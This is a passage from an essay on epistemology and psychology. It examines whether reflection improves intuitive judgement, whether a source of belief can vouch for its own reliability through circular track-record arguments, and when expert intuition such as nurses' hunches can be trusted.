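Whether reflection helps depends on how well a person can spot her own mistakes, as some invented figures show. Suppose a nurse suspects infection in 100 babies, is right about 60 of them, and reviews each case before acting. If she is good at noticing when tiredness has misled her, she might dismiss 40 cases, of which only 10 were infected. Of the 60 she keeps, 50 would be infected, or 83 per cent. But if her second thoughts are no better than tossing a coin, she will dismiss about 50 cases, including about 30 infected babies. Only 60 per cent of the rest will be infected, the same rate as before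 she reviewed them, though she may well feel surer of them.

Kornblith also doubts that Sosa has found two kinds of knowledge. Sosa sometimes allows a person's view of her own reliability to be only implicit. But animals probably have something like that too, since a dog may rely on its nose when it can't see well. The dog would then have reflective knowledge that there is a squirrel in the garden.

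Sosa can answer the regress argument with his definition. The belief that one's hunch is apt must itself be apt, but it needn't be reflective knowledge, so no further level is needed. He also never says that unreflective belief is unsatisfactory, only that reflective knowledge is better. He returns to archery to explain why. A hunter needs to choose her shots well as well as shoot well. If she can't tell which targets are within range, she may hit one through skill but still be lucky to have chosen one she could reach. In the same way, a nurse who knows when to trust her hunches has an ability that another nurse with equally good hunches may lack. Timothy Perrine, in *Against Kornblith Against Reflective Knowledge*, also argues that Sosa can show that reflective knowledge is both superior and a distinct kind of knowledge.

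Sosa's definition stops the regress, but it doesn't answer Kornblith's other point. A nurse's judgement of her own hunches, like the hunter's judgement of range, is valuable only if it is accurate. Sosa makes the same point when he compares reflection with memory.

Miščević makes a related point about philosophical intuition. He thinks that reflection on it should include evidence about how well people's intuitions and reasoning work. Sosa recommends using different abilities to check a source, yet suggests that more theorising of the same armchair kind might vindicate intuitions about logic. Sosa also attributes some errors to lapses in using a competence and others to defects in the competence itself, but Miščević doubts that anyone can tell these apart without knowing how the competence works.

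### The reasons people give

If people reflect by asking themselves why they made a judgement, the value of that reflection depends largely on whether they can tell. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a mock consumer survey in which 52 shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewer asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour as they would explain a stranger's, by picking a cause that sounds plausible.

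Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in 2014 that position may not have been the direct cause of the shoppers' choices. If shoppers went from left to right, comparing each pair with the one before, they might have favoured the latest pair they looked at. A shopper who denied that position had influenced her could then have been right about how she chose, but she would still have been wrong to think she had found a better pair.

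This experiment raises a doubt about the interviews with neonatal nurses, who might also have given plausible causes instead of the real ones. But nurses who were only repeating what sounded plausible would probably not have named signs that were missing from the medical literature.

Giving reasons can also change a judgement. In 1991 Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked for a consumer magazine. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while others answered unrelated questions. The ratings of students who gave no reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with the tasters' ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The average was 0.11 for students who gave reasons. Wilson and Schooler thought that people write down whatever is easy to put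 into words, such as how lumpy a jam is, and then adjust their preferences to fit.

The study was small, and a student who disagrees with the experts about jam isn't necessarily mistaken. No one asked the students how good they were at tasting jam, which is closer to what Sosa means by reflection. The result is evidence against only one kind of reflection, explaining a preference before forming it.

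### Letting the unconscious decide

The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis made the bolder claim that unconscious thought can handle more information than conscious thought. He inferred this from experiments, published in 2004 and 2006, in which he and his colleagues gave people many facts about several cars, flats or possible flatmates. Some participants then thought about the choice, while others did an unrelated task, such as a puzzle, before choosing. Dijksterhuis reported that the distracted participants often chose better when the decision was complex. Across six experiments by supporters of the theory, 62 per cent of distracted participants chose the best option, compared with 31 per cent of those who deliberated.

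Other researchers had trouble finding the effect. In *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, Acker did not confirm it in a test of 98 Australian students and found little evidence for it in a combined analysis of 17 experiments. Supporters replied that it appears only under certain conditions, such as with the right instructions and kind of distracting task.

Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, in *On making the right choice* (2015), designed a large experiment to meet those conditions. They showed 399 students twelve facts about each of four cars or flats, with two and a half seconds for each fact. The best option had nine good features, two others had six, and the worst had three. Each student made one choice after deliberating and another after three minutes of word puzzles. The students picked the best option 58 per cent of the time after deliberating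 and 62 per cent after the puzzles, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who had thought that no effect and an effect like the one in the earlier experiments were equally likely should now be about 89 per cent confident that there is no effect.

The group also combined 61 published comparisons. Forty-five showed no significant difference, twelve favoured distraction and four favoured deliberation. The results favouring distraction came from the less precise studies, and the small overall advantage nearly vanished after a correction for missing studies. Even so, *Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* (2022) reports that citations of this literature were still rising while fewer new studies were appearing.

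Deliberation didn't produce better judgements either. Students who could take as long as they liked spent an average of only 23 seconds deciding, and those who took longer were no more accurate. However, the students could no longer see the facts while they deliberated. Someone choosing a flat in real life can go back to the advertisement or make a list, so the experiment shows only that deliberating from a fading memory adds little.

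### A bat and a ball

Reflection is more likely to help with an often-used arithmetic problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* cites an analysis of 118 studies in which only 32 per cent of people got it right.

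Psychologists have often taken the bat-and-ball problem to show how reflection works. The wrong answer comes to mind at once, and the few people who succeed stop, check it and correct it. But many people don't correct it even with help. Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick ran 59 studies of the problem with more than 72,000 participants. Byrd, in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, reports that nearly half of their online participants stuck to 10 cents after being told that it was wrong. In another version, with prices a hundred times higher, Meyer and Frederick gave people the answer and asked them to type it in, and *A Bat and Ball made me Sad* reports that 23 per cent still failed. Some of them had probably not read the question properly, so the figure doesn't measure how hard it is to correct an intuition.

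A test of eight such problems had a similar result. According to *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, people averaged 2.7 correct answers at first and 3.9 after researchers told them which answers were wrong and let them try again. So they corrected fewer than a quarter of their mistakes, even though they no longer had to find them.

People also sometimes recognise that an intuition is mistaken and follow it anyway. *When intuition overrides reason* (2017) describes research by Walco and Risen in which between a third and a half of participants followed a gut feeling after showing that they understood which choice was more likely to pay off.

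The bat-and-ball problem is also an odd example of intuition. Meyer and Frederick found evidence that most people reach 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, and people are often aware of doing so. For people who are aware of it, the wrong answer is hasty reasoning rather than a judgement whose grounds they can't state.

### Asking for two answers

Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested whether people who reach the correct answer do so by correcting themselves. They asked participants to answer each problem twice. Participants first answered as fast as they could while holding a pattern of dots in memory, which left them little attention for working anything out. They then saw the problem again and could take as long as they liked. If correct answers depend on reflection, they should appear mainly the second time.

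*From bias to sound intuiting* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2021) reports that in studies that ask people for a first answer and then a considered one, more than half of the correct considered answers were already correct at first. But correct first answers are rare on the bat-and-ball problem, because most people get it wrong both times.

In *Intuitive Insight*, Beucler and De Neys (2026) used the method with word puzzles. Participants had to find one word that goes with three others, as "bank" goes with "river", "note" and "account". The two experiments had 100 participants each, and the time limit for the first answer was eight seconds in one and six in the other.

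| | Eight-second limit | Six-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 48% | 50% |
| Correct after reflection | 65% | 67% |
| Share of correct final answers already correct at first | 73% | 71% |

The last row understates how useful reflection was. In the first experiment, about 65 of every 100 attempts ended in a correct answer, and roughly 47 of those had been correct from the start. Reflection therefore corrected about 18 of the 52 attempts that began with a wrong answer, and changed only about one answer from right to wrong. It mattered more on difficult puzzles. For the hardest tenth, only about 30 per cent of correct final answers had been correct at first.

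These puzzles suit both kinds of thinking unusually well because they have no single tempting wrong answer, and anyone who thinks of a word can test it against the three words in the puzzle. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) instead used trick questions, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, when it was Noah who took them. Some people avoided the trick even when they had little chance to deliberate.

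Meyer and Frederick doubt that most correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem are intuitive. Byrd says that in his research, in which people thought aloud, about 20 to 80 per cent of correct answers came without reflection, with the higher rates for the bat-and-ball problem. An answer given in a few seconds may still involve a conscious step or two if the person is good at arithmetic. The exact share of intuitive correct answers is therefore uncertain, but people clearly can reach the right answer without reflection.

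Reasoning can also improve later intuitions. Boissin and colleagues gave 104 people the bat-and-ball problem, explained the answer in a few lines and then gave them a similar problem about fruit. The success rate rose from 21 to 68 per cent. In further experiments with the two-answer method, most people who had received such an explanation solved new problems correctly on the first, hurried attempt, and the improvement lasted at least two months. They no longer had to reason out each answer, but their intuitions had improved because of an explanation that someone had reached by reasoning.

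People may give reflection too much credit. In PsyPost's *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones*, De Neys reports that people say they would rather take advice on a complex problem from a slow, careful reasoner than from an equally accurate intuitive one.

### Do philosophers do better?

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found that the order in which they presented moral cases affected philosophers about as much as other people. This is surprising because moral philosophers spend years reflecting on imagined cases, which should make them hard to sway with irrelevant details. Schwitzgebel and Cushman then ran a larger study, reported in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects.

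In each case, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In Push, someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. In Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person in front of it. Each participant rated Switch and one of the other cases on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. The table shows how many gave both cases the same rating.

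| Participants and cases | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, all cases | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers, all cases | 42% | 52% |

If these figures are representative, at least 21% of people who compared Push with Switch would have judged differently whether the two were equally bad if they had read them in the other order. The shift looks larger among the ethicists, but there were only 99 of them, and the difference between them and other philosophers could be chance.

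Of the philosophers, 77 per cent already knew such cases, and the shift was no smaller among them. This makes it harder to defend the shift as a reasonable response to new information, on the grounds that reading about Push first gives a person something to compare Switch with. Half of the participants were also asked to reflect. They had to wait fifteen seconds before answering and were told to think of arguments on both sides and of other versions of the case. They took about twice as long to answer, but order influenced them just as much.

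The wording of a choice had an even larger effect. Participants chose between saving 200 of 800 people for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone, or between similar options in a nuclear accident. Among philosophers, 79 per cent took the gamble when the options were worded in terms of how many would die, compared with 32 per cent when they were worded in terms of how many would be saved. One defence is that "200 people will be saved" may suggest that at least 200 will be. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should have had the same effect on the next question, but answers to that question moved towards an even split.

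The evidence that philosophers adjust their principles to fit their verdicts is weaker. In the 2012 study, 62 per cent of philosophers who read Switch before Push later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, against 46 per cent of those who read Push first. The doctrine holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect, which would justify treating the two cases differently. Some philosophers therefore seemed to have adopted a principle to support a verdict that the order had produced. In the larger study, the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, and the effect disappeared. However, whether philosophers in that study had read Push or Drop did affect their answers about another principle, concerning harm done face to face.

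The effect on verdicts has held up better. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) says later research has confirmed it. However, Irikefe reports that a similar order effect on a case about knowledge failed to replicate, so the finding shouldn't be extended to every philosophical intuition.

### What second thoughts can check

Philosophers are not generally bad at reflecting. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which philosophers did better than other people on a test that includes the bat-and-ball problem. Anyone who doubts the intuitive answer to that problem can add up the prices and see that the total is wrong. A philosopher who doubts her verdict about Push cannot check it this way. She can look for a principle that supports the verdict, or compare it with her verdicts on other cases, but whatever distorted the first judgement may also distort her choice of principle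 and her other verdicts.

Reflection corrects mistakes when people have something independent to check their judgement against, know how to use it and are willing to change their minds. Without such a check, they can easily produce reasons for what they already think, and feel surer of it without being any more likely to be right. This fits Sosa's advice to examine a source of belief with a different ability, and supports Kornblith's view that reflection has no special authority.

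Linda, the trainee in Darlene's story, had thought about each of the baby's symptoms and found a harmless cause for it. Each explanation was reasonable, and none changed her first impression. She could have corrected that impression using the temperature chart, but only if she had compared the readings with one another instead of checking whether each was within the normal range.

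## What a track record can prove

Linda could have corrected her judgement from the temperature chart because the thermometer did not depend on her opinion of the baby. People often defend a whole source of judgement similarly, by pointing out how often it has been right. How much such a record proves depends on how people checked the judgements. Some sources, including eyesight and memory, seem impossible to check without using them again.

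### A record of the senses

William Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, took up a question that he credited to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. Are people justified in thinking that the basic sources of their beliefs are reliable? The obvious evidence is a track record, and for the senses it would look like this:

1. At nine o'clock Tom looked out of the kitchen window and believed that there was a goldfinch on the fence, and there was.
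2. At ten past nine he looked at the table and believed that there were two cups on it, and there were.
3. The same goes for thousands of other occasions and other people, and 97 per cent of the beliefs were true.
4. So the beliefs that people form by using their senses are usually true.

The argument becomes circular at the words "and there was". Somebody had to find out whether there was a goldfinch, presumably by looking. A camera would not help, because someone would have to look at the photograph. Alston even imagines an ecology so advanced that scientists could work out where the bird must have been, as astronomers worked out where Neptune was before anyone had seen it. But scientists would have to build that ecology on observations. The argument that the senses must be reliable because they help people make successful predictions is circular too, since people use their senses to find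 out whether the predictions came true.

This argument doesn't assume its conclusion as a premise, but anyone who accepts its premises is already relying on the senses. Alston called this epistemic circularity. He called a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use it. He thought that perception, memory, introspection, deduction and induction were probably all basic, though he did not claim to have proved it. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (Lynch and Silva, 2016) also includes rational intuition, the ability to see, for example, that a square cannot have five sides. Nurses' hunches are not basic, because a blood culture can check them.

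### Why the circle may do no harm

Alston argued that a circular argument of this kind can still justify its conclusion. He thought that Tom is justified in believing that there was a goldfinch if he sees the bird and has no strong reason to doubt what he sees. Tom's premises are then justified, and induction can pass their justification on to the conclusion. Tom takes the reliability of his eyes for granted whenever he looks at something, but on Alston's view he doesn't first have to be justified in trusting them. If he did, the argument would fail. Anyone who rejects the personal demand, as Goldman and Huemer do, can defend the argument in much the same way.

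Tom also doesn't have to be able to argue for his premises. In one of Alston's examples, someone has good reason to think a colleague is angry from the way he looks, talks and behaves but, like Darlene at first glance, could not say what the signs were.

Because of the circle, an argument for the reliability of the senses cannot persuade somebody who seriously doubts them, since that person will doubt the premises too. It also cannot satisfy somebody who wants to defend every belief used in the defence. Tom might defend his belief about the goldfinch by appealing to the principle that people may believe what they see. He would then have to defend that principle by showing that eyesight is reliable, which is where he started. Alston concluded that nobody can defend any belief completely, but that people can have justified beliefs without doing so.

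A crystal-ball gazer could use the same form of argument. On Monday she sees rain in Leeds in the ball. On Tuesday she checks by looking into the ball again, and sees wet streets. After a month of this she has a perfect record. Alston could reply that her premises are unjustified because crystal balls are unreliable, whereas Tom's are justified because eyesight is reliable. But he admitted that this was "to offer a stone instead of bread", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* reports. Someone who wants to know which sources to trust learns only that if a source is reliable, its own record can confirm that it is, which is as true of crystal balls as of eyesight.

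In *Against epistemic circularity*, Bondy and Delaplante (2011) conclude that such arguments never justify anything. Suppose a man with a heavy cold sniffs some milk and notices nothing sour. This gives him no reason to think the milk is fresh, because sour milk would have smelt the same to him. The example is convincing, but the paper also relies on a much stronger principle, that an argument cannot give anyone a good reason if nobody could tell it apart from a bad one. A sceptic could apply that principle to eyesight, since nobody can tell ordinary experience from the experience of someone deceived by a demon.

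Bondy makes a more modest case in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*. Many sources, such as tea leaves and crystal balls, are unreliable, yet people could use each of them to produce a flattering record of itself. Anyone who accepted such records would therefore often be wrong, which should worry even a reliabilist. A defender of eyesight could answer that checking eyesight by eyesight is a different process from checking tea leaves by tea leaves, and a much more reliable one. This is the generality problem again, and it leaves the dispute unsettled.

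### Roxanne's fuel gauge

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a case in which circular reasoning looks much worse. Roxanne's car has an accurate fuel gauge, but she has no reason to think that it is accurate and no other way of telling how much fuel she has. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, spreads her reasoning over ten days:

1. Roxanne sees that the needle points to "full".
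2. Because of the reading, she believes that the tank is full.
3. She puts these two beliefs together and concludes that the gauge is right today.
4. After ten days of this, she concludes that the gauge never makes mistakes and is therefore reliable.

Philosophers call this bootstrapping, after the impossible feat of lifting oneself by one's bootstraps. Nearly all of them agree that Roxanne hasn't learnt anything about whether her gauge works, yet simple reliabilism seems to imply that she has. Her eyesight is reliable, and so is her habit of believing the gauge, because the gauge is accurate. Her deduction each day is valid, and generalising from ten varied cases is a reasonable use of induction. If every step is reliable, her conclusion should be justified. Vogel took this as a refutation of reliabilism.

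Cohen points out that the problem arises not just for reliabilism but for any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before a person has justification for thinking the source reliable. On Huemer's principle, for example, if it simply seems to Roxanne that the tank is full when she sees the needle, and she has no reason for doubt, she has some justification for each step.

The obvious remedy is to say that a source gives knowledge only to people who already know it is reliable. This rules out Roxanne's reasoning, but if it applies to eyesight as well, the regress of reasons returns. Someone might try to avoid the regress by saying that people can come to know that a source is reliable at the same time as they gain knowledge from it, as parts of a coherent whole. Sosa's reflective knowledge works roughly like this. Cohen and James Van Cleve object that Roxanne could then reason exactly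 as before, and the only difference would be when her beliefs began to count as knowledge.

Cohen later suggested that people can find a reason to trust perception without using it, by reasoning from a supposition. A person with her eyes shut could suppose that a wall looks red, and reasonably conclude within that supposition that the wall is red and so that its appearance is accurate. Van Cleve replies that a wall's looking red can justify a belief, but supposing that it looks red cannot. He had argued earlier that knowledge of a source's reliability is either easy or impossible to obtain, and that people should accept the easy kind to avoid scepticism. Someone could accept such easy knowledge about eyesight, which nobody could replace, and still find it hard to accept about a fuel gauge.

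Michael Bergmann's answer depends on whether the person has doubts. In one of his examples, a juror doubts that a witness called Hank is trustworthy. When another juror mentions hearing Hank claim to be trustworthy, the first is completely reassured. Bergmann thinks circular reasoning is useless to people who seriously doubt a source, or ought to, but can be harmless for everyone else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Roxanne has no doubts about her gauge and has never learnt whether it works. Bergmann could reply that she ought to have doubts, because gauges sometimes break and she has seen no sign that hers works. But then she was already wrong to believe the gauge on the first day, before she had reasoned in a circle.

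Barnett defends a view of this kind, arguing that anyone who accepts Roxanne's belief about the tank on the first day will find it very hard to reject her later conclusions. If she is justified in believing that the needle points to "full" and that the tank is full, it would be strange to say she should keep an open mind about whether the reading is correct. If she justifiably believes that there were no errors in ten days, it would be just as strange for her to have no view about whether the gauge is reliable. On this view, nobody should trust a source without some prior reason to think it reliable. This requirement comes close to Cummins's calibration demand and, like it, is easier to accept for instruments than for eyesight.

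### Seventeen out of twenty

Probability offers a way of measuring what is wrong with Roxanne's record that doesn't require a complete theory of justification. Suppose a nurse says whether each of 20 sick babies has a blood infection, and her hunches agree with the blood test 17 times. She might be the kind of judge who is right 90 per cent of the time, or she might be no better than a coin, and right half of the time. If her successes and failures are independent of one another, and the blood test is accurate, the two hypotheses compare as follows:

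(0.9¹⁷ × 0.1³) ÷ 0.5²⁰ ≈ 175

The record is about 175 times as probable if she is 90 per cent reliable as if she is guessing. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now be more than 99 per cent sure that she isn't guessing. Someone who had given her only one chance in a hundred of being so good should now put that chance at about 64 per cent. The record is much less informative about exactly how good she is. It is slightly more probable if she is right 80 per cent of the time than if she is right 90 per cent.

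Now suppose there is no blood test, and the only check on each hunch is the hunch itself. She believes a baby is infected because it looks infected to her, then notes that her hunch was correct. Agreement is certain whether she is a good judge or a bad one, so the ratio is 1, and twenty successes should not change anyone's opinion of her. For the same reason, Roxanne's ten days with the gauge give her no evidence that it is reliable.

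Many real checks fall between these extremes. Suppose the hospital compares the nurse's hunches with those of a colleague who adopts her opinion four times out of five and otherwise judges independently, with 90 per cent accuracy. The table shows that their agreement proves little.

| Check on 20 hunches | Agreements | Chance if she is 90% reliable | Chance if she is guessing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
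| Blood test | 20 | 12% | 0.0001% | 127,000 to 1 |
| Blood test | 17 | 19% | 0.1% | 175 to 1 |
| Blood test | 10 | 0.0006% | 18% | 1 to 27,000 |
| Colleague who usually copies her | 20 | 48% | 12% | 4 to 1 |
| The hunches themselves | 20 | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |

The blood test is informative partly because it could have shown that her hunches were unreliable. If only ten of her hunches had agreed with it, the hospital would have had overwhelming evidence that she was closer to guessing than to 90 per cent accuracy.

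Beddor uses similar reasoning to defend reliabilism against Vogel. Before the ten days begin, Roxanne has some degree of confidence that her gauge would be reliable, given a particular series of readings. If she follows the Bayesian rule, she adopts exactly that degree of confidence once she has seen those readings. Her beliefs about the tank cannot raise it, because she drew them from the readings. Beddor thinks this rule is, under suitable conditions, the most reliable way to revise confidence, so he can say that Roxanne's method falls short by the reliabilist's own standard.

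A source's own reports can sometimes be evidence about its reliability. In another of Barnett's examples, Raymond visits an island of knights, who always answer correctly, knaves, who always answer incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. He asks a stranger whether he is a knight, and the stranger says yes. A knight or a knave would always say yes, but a fool would say it only half the time. If the three types are equally common, the chance that the stranger is a knight rises from 33 to 40 per cent. If he gives the same answer ten times, he is almost certainly not a fool, but he is still as likely to be a knave as a knight.

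Checking for consistency can expose random error, but not systematic error. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* contrasts a witness who merely claims to be reliable with one who gives a large body of testimony, which a critical listener can search for contradictions. Eyesight supplies so much of this testimony that people would soon notice if it were random. But a person's visual experience would be just as consistent if it misled her systematically.

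### Which intuitions have a check?

A blood culture provides an independent check on Darlene's hunches, and a prospector can have his pebble assayed. Someone who senses that a friend is upset can often ask her. The result of the check must not depend on the hunch, but it can depend on other things the person trusts. A technician has to use her eyes to read a blood culture, just as Darlene uses hers to look at a baby, but the technician will see the same result whether Darlene is an expert or a fraud. Norton (2020), in *Circularity*, argues that anyone who traces enough relations of inductive support will eventually find circles. If he is right, rejecting every test with a circle somewhere in its support would leave a hospital with no tests.

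Verdicts about the surgeon and the healthy visitor are different. Suppose a woman says that her moral sense has never let her down. She remembers dozens of verdicts and is sure that all of them were correct. But if she is sure only because they still seem correct to her, she is using her moral sense to check itself. The fact that her verdicts haven't changed is evidence that her moral sense isn't random, but not that it is accurate, because a consistent prejudice would have left the same memories. She therefore can't use this track record to support her verdicts, though something other than a track record may justify them.

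Even where a check exists, a record may be partly circular. Suppose a nurse's hunches are no more accurate than coin flips, and 17 out of 34 are right. If she remembers every success but only three of her failures, she will remember being right 17 times out of 20. This matches the record that favoured real skill by 175 to 1, but selective memory could easily have produced it without any skill.

A hospital can make a similar mistake. If it counts a baby as infected whenever a physician prescribes antibiotics, and physicians usually prescribe them because a nurse has warned of an infection, it will find that nurses are nearly always right. Even complete and accurate records may mostly measure how often physicians listen to nurses. To find out whether the nurses are right, the hospital would have to use a test whose result did not depend on the nurse's judgment.

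### Can reason vouch for itself?

People who ask for proof that intuition is reliable usually expect reason to supply it, so it is fair to ask what proves that reason is reliable. In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a dialogue in which a tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but does not accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant that if the first two statements are true, the sides are equal. The tortoise grants this and still does not accept the conclusion. Achilles then asks him to grant that if all three statements are true, the sides are equal, and so on without end. The usual moral is that a rule of reasoning cannot be just one more premise, and that at some point a person has to draw the conclusion.

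Proofs that a rule is valid run into the same difficulty. One basic rule lets us infer Q from "P" and "if P, then Q". To show that this rule never leads from truth to falsehood, a logician can argue as follows: if both premises are true, then Q is true; both premises are true; therefore, Q is true. But this argument uses the rule. Philosophers call it rule-circular because it relies on the rule as a way of reasoning without stating it as a premise.

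In 1976 the philosopher Susan Haack pointed out that the same method can defend the fallacy of inferring P from "if P, then Q" and "Q". Suppose both premises are true. Then Q is true, and if P is true, so is Q. Someone who already reasons in this fallacious way will conclude that P is true, and therefore that the inference has led from true premises to a true conclusion.

Induction is in a similar position. In the eighteenth century David Hume argued that no deductive proof could show that the future will resemble the past, because people can imagine a change in the course of nature without contradicting themselves. Appealing to past experience would not help either, because that assumes the past is a guide to the future. In Beddor's example, the more green emeralds a man called Ira sees, the less he expects the next one to be green. If a friend points out that this policy has always failed,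 Ira can answer that, by his way of reasoning, it is now more likely to succeed.

Reason therefore has no defence that doesn't use reason, and in that respect it is no better off than rational intuition or perception. Reasoning itself also relies on intuition. When people see that a conclusion follows, they don't usually infer this from something else, and if Carroll is right, they couldn't always do so. Seeing that it follows is an intuition by the definition used here, and the tortoise seems to lack it.

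This doesn't put hunches in general on a par with logic, because a hospital can test nurses' hunches without relying on them. In a 1993 book, Alston argued that people have no real alternative to their most deeply rooted ways of forming beliefs. Crispin Wright has suggested that people are entitled to take some things for granted, without evidence, because otherwise they could not inquire into anything. Critics reply that these arguments show that it is sensible to rely on logic and the senses, but not that logic and the senses lead to the truth. Even if Alston and Wright are correct, their arguments support relying only on what people cannot do without. That may include the intuition that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it does not include a gambler's feeling about the next spin of the wheel.

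Logic and induction have also had far more opportunities to fail. Haack's fallacy can pass its own test, but it soon leads to false conclusions elsewhere. Suppose Rex is a dog. If Rex is a cat, he has four legs, and he does have four legs, so someone who reasons by the fallacy would conclude that he is a cat, which anyone can see is false. Ira will be surprised by one green emerald after another. People who learn from such failures are using induction, so this proof would not satisfy Hume. But deduction and induction constantly lead us to expect things that perception could contradict, whereas a verdict about the surgeon leads us to expect few such things.

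### Giving reasons to other people

Alston thought that circular arguments could justify beliefs even though they could not persuade a determined doubter. Lynch and Silva argue that this view has worse consequences than he realised. In their example, Susan forms beliefs by looking, as most people do. Sally has the same experiences, but always believes that she is in a computer simulation and that what she seems to see isn't there. She acts as though it were, so she gets on perfectly well. When Susan remarks on the beauty of a lake in front of them, Sally replies that there is no lake.

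Susan can cite her record of accurate observations, but she realises that Sally could construct a record of her own in the same way. Both women expect the same experiences, so the ratio is again 1 and no further observation will help. Lynch and Silva think Susan would be blameless if she became less sure that her eyes are reliable. But if Alston is right, her circular argument still justifies her in trusting them, and she may justifiably believe that it does. She would then blamelessly doubt something she believes she has justification to believe, which Lynch and Silva consider impossible. A supporter of Alston could question whether Susan is blameless, since meeting one person with a strange theory seems a poor reason to doubt one's eyes.

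Michael Lynch's larger concern is what people owe one another. In his sense, giving someone a reason means offering something she could recognise as a reason by her own principles. If two people disagree about a basic principle, such as whether to trust observation, the only arguments for it are circular, and neither can give the other a reason. Lynch doesn't think this destroys anybody's knowledge. But he and Silva argue that living in a civil society involves being willing to defend one's principles, including principles about what to believe, when practical decisions depend on them. People who give up on this can still change each other's minds, for example by advertising or brainwashing, but not by reasoning together.

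Lynch (2009) therefore looks for practical reasons where theoretical ones run out. He imagines people choosing, under fair conditions, which methods of forming beliefs their society should favour. He argues that they would choose ones that are repeatable, adaptable to different problems, open to public view and widely available. Observation and logic do well by these standards, while a revelation that only one person can receive does badly. Lynch doesn't need to assume that observation is reliable, so he avoids the circle.

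Lynch's argument also does not show that the favoured methods lead to the truth. Anyone can cast a horoscope from published tables, and two people who follow the same rules will get the same result, but horoscopes fail when tested. The advantage of a public method is that other people can test it and find such failures. The argument is most persuasive as a reason for making methods open to that kind of test when decisions affect other people.

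Darlene's glance does poorly by Lynch's standards, because the physician on the telephone could not repeat it or see what she saw. Comparing her hunches with blood cultures would do much better, since the physician could read the results and another hospital could repeat the study. A mother who thinks her son looks ill can take him to a doctor without showing anyone her record. But if a hospital acts on nurses' hunches, parents can reasonably ask how it has tested those hunches.

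## When expert intuition is accurate

A hospital that has never tested its nurses' hunches can still learn from tests of other professionals, though for decades the results seemed to conflict. Researchers who watched chess players and firefighters at work admired their intuition. Others compared psychologists' predictions with simple formulas and found that the formulas usually did better. Gary Klein belonged to the first tradition, naturalistic decision making, and Daniel Kahneman to the second, heuristics and biases. They expected to disagree about a great deal, but by 2009, after several years of work on a joint paper, they largely agreed about when to trust a professional's intuition. Their remaining differences were mostly emotional. Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident experts proved wrong, and Klein enjoyed hearing about formal procedures that had failed.

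### Recognition

In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues studied how the commanders of fire crews make good decisions when they have no time to compare options. The commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to narrow the choice to two. The fire reminded them of a familiar pattern, which brought a plan to mind, and they then imagined carrying it out. If they saw no problem, they used the plan. If it had a flaw, they changed it, and if they couldn't easily do that, they moved on to the next most plausible plan. Intuition supplied the plan and conscious thought tested it, so the commanders' success isn't evidence for intuition alone.

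Chess players do something similar. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters quickly thought of a few very good moves, while weaker players often never considered the best ones. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes a later experiment in which players looked briefly at a board and then tried to recall it. Masters did better than novices if the position could have come from a real game, but not if the pieces were placed at random, which suggests that masters were not simply born with better memories.

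Herbert Simon, who worked on that experiment, estimated with William Chase that a master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns. Simon described intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information contains the answer. A nurse sees that a baby is ill in the same way that someone sees that a friend is tired. Neither needs to know what the cue was, but there must have been one, and they must have had a chance to learn what it meant.

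### Two conditions for skill

Kahneman and Klein turned these requirements into two conditions. First, the environment must be regular enough that observable cues correlate with the outcomes people are trying to judge. Second, people need a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Chess meets both conditions. The rules never change, and players often find out within minutes that a move was bad. Firefighting also meets them fairly well, because a building usually shows some sign before it collapses, and commanders soon see whether they were right. But the same commanders may have had no chance to learn how a skyscraper behaves when the heat shielding on its frame is damaged.

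Picking shares fails the first condition. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Traders get fast and exact feedback, but they can learn almost nothing from it about which share to buy next.

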